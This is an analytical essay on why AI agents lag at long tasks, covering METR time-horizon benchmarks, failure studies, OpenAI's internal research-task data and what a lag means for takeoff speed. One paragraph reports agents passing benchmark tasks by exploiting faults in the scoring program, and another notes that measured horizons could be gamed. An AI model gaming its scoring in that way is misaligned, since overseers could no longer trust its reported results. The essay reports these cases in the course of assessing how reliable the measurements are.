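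The researchers lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent could not skip, such as checking a file's permissions. For the website and robot tasks, they combined several independent tasks into one. Over 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success typically held up for small extensions and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on website tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks.

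A language model then sorted the failures into seven types, and a run could have more than one. The study calls a failure a "memory limitation" when information has dropped out of the agent's context, and "catastrophic forgetting" when the information is still there but the agent ignores it. In one example of forgetting, an agent that is supposed to buy only new products adds a refurbished one to the basket after a long series of pages. A larger context window would help with memory limitations but not with catastrophic forgetting.

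Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. The results in the body of the paper only partly support this, because the chart of failure types groups them by domain, not by task length. Memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of failures in the chart. The other 72.5% includes planning errors, but also misread instructions, accumulated mistakes and trouble with the environment.

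The automated grading is another weakness. Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels reached 0.84, but they were compared with only one human annotator's, also on 40 runs. The model may therefore have matched one person's interpretation of categories that experts interpret somewhat differently, and 40 runs are few for checking seven types of failure.

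The results still bear on Byrnes's argument, because a lack of accumulated understanding can't explain the agents' failures. Bob could take over a half-finished purchase of headphones in a minute, yet agents failed once such tasks became a little longer or they had to do several together. The plotted results come from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, so newer models may do much better.

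### Attempts to give agents a memory

*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* describes a model's weights and its context as two memory systems with no path between them, and compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep old memories but cannot form new ones. The post says models perfectly recall everything in their context, which is hard to reconcile with agents overlooking instructions that are still there. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts models with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex changes slowly, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones.

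Enlarging the context window has been slow. According to Understanding AI's *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, leading models had been stuck at around a million tokens for a couple of years. At the rate Barak and Edelman estimate a worker takes in information, that many tokens would last half a year. An agent uses them up much faster, because every file it opens and every error message goes in word for word.

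Better notes are a cheaper option. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training a model to write notes for its own later use and scoring it on how well it then does on similar and different tasks, with a penalty for long notes. This would reward the model for both writing useful notes and understanding them. The post warns that the notes might become too dense for people to read, and its author had not yet tried the method.

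Other groups want to put new knowledge into the weights. In February 2026 the AI company Sakana published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces a small set of extra weights for the model, without the usual wait for fine-tuning. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning, which for him requires forming new concepts and building on them. The founders of the start-up Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, also want to train new contexts into the weights. The founders, who have a product to sell, say that poor understanding of those contexts now limits models' usefulness more than a lack of raw intelligence does.

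### Telling the two explanations apart

Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be expensive, because developers would have to train a large model from scratch on data stripped of a subject that appears almost everywhere in science. A simulated version of his strange machine would be cheaper. Researchers could invent a device with unpublished rules, let agents experiment with it for several weeks, and test the agents each week with new questions they must answer quickly. One agent would keep the full record in its context, a second would rely on its own notes, and a third would be fine-tuned on its record every night. A person would study the same device for comparison.

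If the agents with the record or the notes improved as steadily as the person, longer context and better notes would probably be enough. If only the fine-tuned agent kept up with the person, the knowledge would have to go into the weights, but existing training methods could do that. If only the person kept improving, that would be good evidence that AI needs a new way of learning.

The researchers could also give an agent's notes to a person new to the task. If she could continue from them when a fresh copy of the agent could not, the notes would be adequate and the problem would be the agent's ability to learn from them. If neither could continue, the notes would be the first thing to improve.

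Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because companies replace their models every few months. An agent that is better at a firm's private code in December than in June may have learned the code, or it may be running on a newer model. The comparison has to keep the model fixed and use a task not covered in its training data, such as the new video game in Cotra's harder test.

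## What benchmarks show about longer tasks

Experiments like these could show why agents fail at long tasks. Benchmarks are less useful for finding causes, but they measure how quickly AI is becoming able to do longer tasks, which is enough to estimate the calendar lag.

### The lag in months

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the calendar lag between two task lengths is

lag = D × log₂(T₂ / T₁)

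where D is the doubling time, T₁ the shorter length and T₂ the longer one. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, and log₂ 40 is about 5.3, so the horizon has to double 5.3 times.

| From one hour to | Doublings | Lag at 3.6 months each | Lag at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-hour day | 3.0 | 11 months | 21 months |
| A 40-hour week | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |
| A 2,000-hour working year | 11.0 | 39 months | 77 months |

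METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. Using METR's revised estimates of January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

If the length of task AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to get from one length to another depends only on their ratio. Going from one minute to 40 minutes takes as long as going from an hour to a 40-hour work week. A lag of two or three years between hour-long and week-long tasks is therefore consistent with smooth exponential growth. If long-horizon agency is a special obstacle, doublings should take longer once tasks pass a certain length, whereas Kokotajlo's forecast of accelerating growth requires each doubling to take less time.

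Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 50% horizon of about an hour in early 2025. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a 50% success rate on week-long tasks in autumn 2026 and on year-long tasks in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, they would do so in spring 2028 and mid-2031. These dates apply only to the kind of software task that METR uses.

### From one hour to sixteen

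METR fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to data from models released up to March 2025, and the exponential curve fitted much better than the other two. Of the three, only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a finite date, so the early data did not support Kokotajlo's forecast.

Growth has sped up since then. The journalist Timothy B. Lee lists METR's estimates for several leading models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last column below is calculated from his rounded figures.

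| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Four models are too few to establish a trend, but other estimates suggest a similar one. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimates that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but that didn't happen. He saw somewhat faster progress than before, but no very large jump.

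In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed some flawed ones. METR (2026) then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. The choice of tasks still makes some difference. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks and is about three hours in Lee's list, an increase of more than a third of a doubling.

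*METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation. Spending on reinforcement learning could then no longer grow much faster than total spending. Ord expects a slowdown for a similar reason.

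METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five hours to 66, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress even at the faster rate. METR's David Rein said publicly that the measurement was extremely noisy. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. As Lee says, the apparent acceleration in those months may be a statistical artefact.

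On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, it can't show whether growth had sped up or slowed down. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the model had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success level, and that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80%. He is right that the result is far from reliable performance.

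Because there are no direct measurements above 16 hours, some forecasters estimate horizons from broader test scores. Technology writer Ramez Naam explains the usual rule in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Among the models METR has tested, every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index in a similar way to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he means with 50% success, that is about what the faster rate in the table predicts for autumn 2026. But these estimates assume that the past relationship between scores and horizons continues, so they can't confirm that the relationship still holds.

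On 20 November 2026, METR extended the scale in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on the update in MIT Technology Review. According to this summary, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, although models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. The summary gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. At that rate, models would reach week-long tasks about 21 months after hour-long ones. Continued exponential growth counts against the idea that progress stops soon after tasks exceed a day. A more gradual slowdown would be harder to rule out, because it takes several doublings to tell a four-month doubling time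 from one that is slowly getting longer.

### Thin data at the long end

The original time horizons were based mostly on tasks that took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By the time METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. With so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the result.

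There were also few tasks in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet faced only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and failed them all. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching its model to hack. If so, the failures were weak evidence about long-horizon agency, and a developer could have raised the measured horizon just by training on such contests.

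Human timings are another source of error. For 29% of the tasks in the current suite, METR had no valid human timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin complains that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group drawn from its own circles. METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

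An error that changes all the timings by the same factor would matter little. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, all the horizons would halve, but the doubling time and the lag for a given ratio of lengths would stay the same. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks matter more. If the short tasks have accurate timings but those listed at 20 hours take 40, the most capable models' horizons would be twice what the chart shows, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one. Such errors are probably more likely for very long tasks, since few organisations will pay several people to spend a month each on the same job.

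The score also depends on what counts as cheating. Agents sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to find these cases, then corrects the scores where necessary. Even careful reviewers might disagree about whether an unexpected shortcut is cheating or a clever solution. Suppose a model appears to pass half its attempts at eight-hour tasks, and reviewers decide that a fifth of those passes were cheating. Its success rate falls from 50% to 40%, so its odds of success fall by a third. If the odds fall by a third at every task length, and β in METR's curve is 1, the horizon drops from eight hours to five hours and 20 minutes. At the faster rate of progress, models would take about two months to make up that difference.

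Finally, METR's tasks leave out many of the things that make long projects difficult. Witkin cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. The tasks do not require agents to work with other agents, and few require them to conserve a scarce resource or carry a severe penalty for a mistake. An agent may therefore do very well on tests where hardly any mistakes are fatal, but fail at a project of the same length where some are.

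### Some doublings are easier than others

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then looked at how this difficulty changed with human time.

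Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curves also predicted results better, on all 12 measures, for groups of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back when fitting them. The advantage was uncertain for most individual systems. It was largest for systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

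The formula for calendar lag needs a correction if doublings differ in difficulty. A more general version is

lag = (d(T₂) − d(T₁)) / r

where d(T) is the difficulty of tasks of length T and r is how much difficulty AI systems gain the ability to handle each month. When difficulty rises evenly with each doubling, this gives the same answer as before. If instead each doubling beyond 30 hours were twice as hard as the ones before it, getting from 30 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take about 18 months at today's faster rate, rather than nine.

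Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's overall ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's original horizons almost exactly, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of overall progress even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. The flat stretch ends at about half an hour, so it barely affects the lag between hour-long tasks and the longest ones in this suite.

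It does show that difficulty need not rise evenly with task length, but the suite Nguyen and Fithian analysed stops at about 30 hours. They warn that beyond this length the curve could become unusually steep or flat again, and that METR's standard fit would not reveal the change. Several of the earlier arguments amount to guesses about this part of the curve. If Byrnes is right that some projects require weeks of accumulated understanding, the curve should be steep wherever such projects become common. Kokotajlo thinks a four-week project needs few skills beyond those of a two-week one, which implies that the curve will flatten.

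### Lag in other kinds of work

AI researcher Cole Wyeth has claimed that more agentic domains lag by years and also improve more slowly. METR's evidence fits the claim about lag better than the claim about slower improvement. METR compared several domains and found time horizons of very different lengths but similar exponential trends. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

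A large difference in horizon can mean a lag of years. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, the field is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at 3.6 months per doubling and nearly four at seven months. If the field also improved more slowly, as Wyeth claims, the lag would grow. At one doubling a year, the field would take 6.6 years to reach software's current level.

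Self-driving cars are probably the best-known case of slow progress in a domain that requires constant action, but some of the delay comes from the very high reliability a car needs before it is useful. Using a computer through web pages also looks hard. In the HORIZON experiment, agents' success fell off sooner on website tasks than on operating-system and database tasks. The experiment did not follow successive generations of models, so it is evidence that agents are worse at website tasks, not that they are improving at them more slowly.

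In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of jobs. Where the link is weak, AI may fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones, so a horizon in minutes means little and there may be hardly any lag between short and long tasks to measure.

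Even where the link is stronger, horizons from different tests are hard to compare. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of math problems solved by programming. It cautions that the resulting horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the task family and the mix of attempts available for each model. A one-hour horizon in mathematics may therefore represent a quite different level of ability from a one-hour horizon in software.

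The calendar lag can also be estimated from work that AI agents do inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success on the shorter tasks rose fairly steadily, it passed 35% around the end of June or early July. The longer tasks, which are about twice as long, reached 35% in October, a little over three months later. That lag is close to METR's recent doubling times, even though these are real tasks and not a benchmark. The estimate is rough because it uses only two dates and two groups of tasks, and OpenAI is reporting on its own systems. The gap in success rates barely changed, from 10 percentage points in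 March to 11 in October.

The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. Some of that spread may reflect differences in task length, but the lag can evidently be long for some of a field's work and almost zero for the rest.

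Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the companies' data. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Each gap is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the faster rate.

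Part of the gap exists because the two sides base human time on different people. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that experts who know the work may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, or about half a year.

He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the most direct support here for the second half of Wyeth's claim, but an 80% horizon can barely change even while agents improve quickly on long tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups gives an 80% horizon of roughly 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Over the same months, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The slow growth at 80% in this case seems to come from persistent failures on some shorter tasks rather than from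 particular difficulty with longer ones.

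## Work that is hard to check, inside and outside the laboratories

OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring a training run than at writing the code that runs a finished model, and this gap is much wider than the one between shorter and longer tasks. So AI may be weak at work that lacks clear, quick feedback, whatever its length, and long projects may seem hard for it mainly because so many of them lack such feedback.

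Length and ease of checking can vary separately, as these examples show.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Repair a function so that a failing test passes | Grade the strength of a philosophical argument |
| Long | Write a program that must match the behaviour of an existing one | Find and pursue a new direction for a research group |

If length is the main obstacle, AI should do well at both tasks in the top row and badly at both in the bottom row. If the main obstacle is the difficulty of checking the work, AI should do well in the left-hand column and badly in the right-hand one. The two obstacles could also combine, so that length does little harm until an agent can no longer tell whether its work is going well.

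Most benchmarks cover only the left-hand column, because a program has to score them. Witkin quotes METR's statement that automatic scoring makes its tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. We can therefore learn a lot from growth in METR's horizons about progress down the left-hand column, but very little about the right-hand one.

Other measures of progress have the same gap. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, described striking gains from reasoning models in fields where answers are easy to verify. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% within the year. But all the tests they listed have answer keys, so the gains can't be compared with progress on hard-to-check work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities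 accelerated* finds a clear speed-up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that harder-to-verify tasks may not have shared in it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attached a similar warning to its November study of progress at Anthropic.

### Very large tasks with cheap checks

If Greenblatt's 2026 forecast is right, a task's length is not much of an obstacle by itself. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he considered software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. He expected AI's 50% time horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind to reach years to decades by the end of 2026, and its 90% horizon to be much shorter, closer to hours or days.

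These two figures imply an unusually flat success curve. If β in METR's formula is 1, the 90% horizon is a ninth of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of two working years (4,000 hours) would mean a 90% horizon of about 11 weeks. For the 90% horizon to be one eight-hour day, β would have to be about 0.35. Greenblatt notes that such success rates mostly reflect differences between tasks and only partly an agent's bad luck on a given task. An agent might finish a project that would take a person years, yet fail at a one-day job because it can't do some part of the job.

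Greenblatt thinks the horizons are long because an agent can write its own tests and then spend an enormous amount of time improving its work against them. When a bad decision makes a test fail or a score drop, the agent tries something else. Several AI systems can write tests separately, which makes it less likely that one misunderstanding ruins the project. Under these conditions an agent repairs errors as fast as it makes them, and Greenblatt thinks horizons on these tasks are already growing faster than exponentially as a result.

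Easy checks help the developer score attempts in training and help the agent correct its work as it goes. On some tasks, only the developer can check the work. For example, a developer can grade a model's attempts at a maths problem against a known answer that the model can't see while working. Greenblatt thinks AI's performance drops a great deal when the agent can't check its own work, with a much smaller further drop when the developer can't check it either. If he is right, scarce reward in training explains less of the lag than the first premise of the argument implies, and much of the difficulty arises while the agent is working.

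Part of Greenblatt's evidence comes from two software projects that he estimated would take people three to 30 years. He ran agents on them in a harness he had written, and the agents did what looked to him like three to 12 months of useful work. One project matched or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best free program of its type. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going or clean up their code. He also cites a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own.

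A third trial shows how much the agents' progress depends on good ideas. Greenblatt gave them an AI research task that was easy to check but required improving something people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They mostly tried small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones deserved time.

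From this and other evidence, he estimated that on 1 March 2026 the 50% horizon on easy-to-check software tasks that need few new ideas was between a month and several years, if the agents could spend about what a person would cost. That was around 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a ratio well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a ratio of about four.

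The examples support the estimate less strongly than they seem to. Greenblatt did not name his two projects, so others can't inspect them. A time horizon is also based on finished tasks, and an agent that does a year's useful work on a three-year project has not finished it. Under METR's pass-or-fail scoring, both projects might count as failures. The projects are good evidence that agents can keep making progress for a very long time, but weaker evidence that agents complete half of all such projects.

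There seems to be no direct test of his forecast for the end of the year, but METR's figures allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range for March. Todd later estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models, and the same multiple gives 600 to 800 hours, or about four to five months. Starting from Todd's estimate, a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would require a gap of 50 to 67 times. The lower end of the forecast is therefore plausible if the gap has widened since March, but a horizon of two decades (40,000 hours) would require a gap of at least 1,000 times.

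Mathematics provides another case of machine-checked work. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This task fits Greenblatt's mechanism closely, because a computer can immediately check after each cut whether the proof still holds.

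Finding the proof presumably took new ideas, and Greenblatt's forecast leaves out tasks that need them. If the result stands, quick and reliable checking may help with inventive work too. But a person took part, and Zvi mentions the proof only briefly. A checker also can't verify that the statement in Lean is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people still have to do that.

### Two tests of judgement

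METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues examined abilities relevant to AI research, included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AI can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

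The same article qualifies the first result by adding that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now, in METR's words, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". It doesn't specify where the bar is. This is consistent with the first result if a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it. In that case, the models have improved a good deal in a year, but the improvement has not yet saved METR's staff any work.

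The number of designs also matters, and the article doesn't give it. If there were ten designs and the staff rejected them all, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With a hundred designs, the limit would be about 3%. It would also help to know how many designs by human newcomers the same staff would have accepted.

Designing an evaluation may take a person weeks, and there is no quick test of whether the design is good, so a model's poor performance could be due to either the task's length or the difficulty of checking the work. Grading an argument is a better test because it is a short task, which rules out accumulated errors and a full context window as causes of poor performance. The models' weaker grading is therefore better explained by the difficulty of checking than by length, although the article doesn't report how far behind people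 they were.

In its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a collection of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks, and the November task may have drawn on the same material. The standard of comparison is still a set of human opinions, so a model that disagrees with the raters may have misunderstood the argument or may have noticed a flaw they missed. There is rarely such doubt when a program fails. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

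Greenblatt saw the same weakness when he tried to automate small AI safety projects. He found that the biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement, because they made somewhat bad choices or approved work that wasn't good. They could still do fairly large pieces of straightforward projects, which would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He often made up for their poor judgement by having them work much more thoroughly, including on things of little value. This is affordable when computation is cheap, but it would be a bad way to run experiments that cost millions of dollars each.

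He thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. One explanation he considers is that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, and that pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If time horizons double every four months, an equivalent gain in judgement would then take eight to 12 months. But he thinks pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, which would shorten that time.

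AI's shortage of judgement may not last long. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes much discussion of "research taste", the ability to recognise promising ideas and experiments, as the main remaining limit on automating AI research. Yet the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose new timelines he is discussing, expect AI to become able to take over that research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They more or less agree with Greenblatt about what AI lacks, but disagree with him about how soon it will gain it.

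### How OpenAI counts success

OpenAI's internal figures are valuable because they come from real work that its researchers gave to coding agents. But the company has to decide afterwards what each task was, how long it would have taken a person, and whether the agent succeeded.

In its September 2026 report, OpenAI says it used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and did not plot a group for any month in which it had fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

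Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the right-hand column of the table. A request to fix a broken script usually has a clear result, but a request for ideas about why a training method works may not. Suppose that agents succeed at half of 80 tasks with clear outcomes and a fifth of 20 tasks without them. The published success rate would be 50%, but the rate for all 100 tasks would be 44%.

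The September report also counted tasks as successes if a person helped. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI instead highlighted what agents complete on their own, which is closer to long-horizon agency. The success rates that rose sharply between March and October are for this unassisted work. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their figures do not form a single series.

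Agents don't always do better on work that is easier to check. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, between August and October agents had an estimated success rate of 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. If only checkability mattered, we would expect the opposite order, because a program can easily test whether infrastructure code runs but not whether a status report is good.

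Length may explain part of this, because many status reports take only minutes to write. Failures may also be easier to notice in some kinds of work than in others. Broken code stops running, but a summary that leaves out the most important result may look fine to the classifier and even to the person who asked for it. Measured success on hard-to-check work may therefore be too high. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that work they appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

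### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Google's chart, published with the release of its Gemini Argon model, covers only one period, so it shows a level of ability but no trend.

His 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than the projections he compares them with. Those projections are about 8.8 and 6.2 hours, while the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with that measurement, the gaps would be 15 and 27 times. Some extrapolation is reasonable because the companies now have better models than Mythos Preview, but part of the gap comes from that extrapolation.

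The difference between experts' and newcomers' times explains more of the gap, and a tenfold correction for it would shrink the gap to only three- or fourfold. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimated that horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks, and he saw no sign that this gap was growing quickly. But a tenfold correction is near the top of what is plausible for most work, so the real gap may well be larger than he estimated.

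An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as asked, perhaps because the request was ambiguous or a tool was broken. If a share f of tasks fails for such reasons, and β is again 1, the chance of success becomes

p = (1 − f) / (1 + t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon on the remaining tasks. With no impossible tasks, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. If 10% of tasks are impossible, it falls to an eighth of h, and if 15% are, to a sixteenth. At 20% there is no 80% horizon at all, however capable the agent is. The 50% horizon is much less affected, and falls by only 30% when 15% of tasks are impossible.

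Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure to correct for this, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the calculation shows that a modest error in the adjustment could double or halve the result. METR's benchmark has fewer such failures because people have prepared and tested its tasks in advance.

If the horizon on real work were growing as fast as the one on benchmarks, none of this would matter much for long. At four months per doubling, AI would close even a hundredfold gap in a little over two years. His case for a long delay therefore depends mainly on his finding that, between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

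That finding could come from a change in the tasks. OpenAI said in its September report that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer work more often. People would naturally do this as agents improve, and tasks that take a human about the same time could also become harder. The invented figures below show how this can affect results for tasks of the same length.

| Task type | Share, earlier | Success, earlier | Share, later | Success, later |
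|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 75% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Hard | 25% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 65% | 100% | 60% |

The agents in this example improve at both kinds of task, but their overall success rate falls because people now trust them with harder tasks. The success rate could also rise without any change in the model, if researchers learn which requests agents handle well and stop making the others, or learn to write clearer instructions. OpenAI's remark about harder tasks makes the first effect more likely, but doesn't show how large it is.

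Four months is also a very short period. On the benchmark trend, the horizon should have doubled about once between June and October, and a moderate change in the mix of tasks could hide one doubling. Naam has good grounds for saying that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can safely give to an agent, but his evidence that agents are improving slowly at real work is much weaker.

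OpenAI could test the claim more directly by keeping a few hundred completed research tasks, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and running each new model on them. The researchers who first did the work could grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the set included easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks of the same length, the company would also learn whether length or difficulty of checking is holding its agents back.

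## How a lag could slow takeoff

If AI's ability to carry out long tasks lags, AI will do many of the short tasks in a project while people still plan the work, fit the pieces together and judge the result. The speed of the whole project then depends mostly on the people.

### People set the pace

Suppose AI does a share f of the work, and does it s times as fast as people did. The overall speed-up is

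1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over 80 hours of a 100-hour research project and works 100 times as fast as people, its part takes 48 minutes. People still need 20 hours for the rest. The project finishes in 20.8 hours, 4.8 times as fast as before, and people's work makes up 96% of that time.

| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
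|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI does 80% of the work, making it another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 5.0 times. Cutting people's share of the work from 20% to 5% more than triples the speed-up.

A longer time horizon can reduce the share of the work that people must do. Suppose a person spends 12 minutes briefing an agent and checking its work on each task that would take an hour by hand, a share of 20%. If the agent can do eight-hour tasks and each needs 24 minutes of a person's time, the share falls to 5%, and the speed-up rises from just under 5 times to about 17 times, even though the agent works no faster.

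Now suppose that ten years of research at the human pace separate today's AI from some later milestone. A speed-up of 4.8 shortens the wait to about 25 months, and one of 16.8 to about seven months. If AI did everything 100 times as fast, it would take five weeks. A lag therefore makes takeoff slower than it would be without one, though still much faster than research today. (It also leaves room for a jump when AI takes over the last share.)

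### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) turns this kind of reasoning into a forecast in years by modelling the world economy and AI research. It measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations would profit from using AI for the task and could make the necessary changes within a year.

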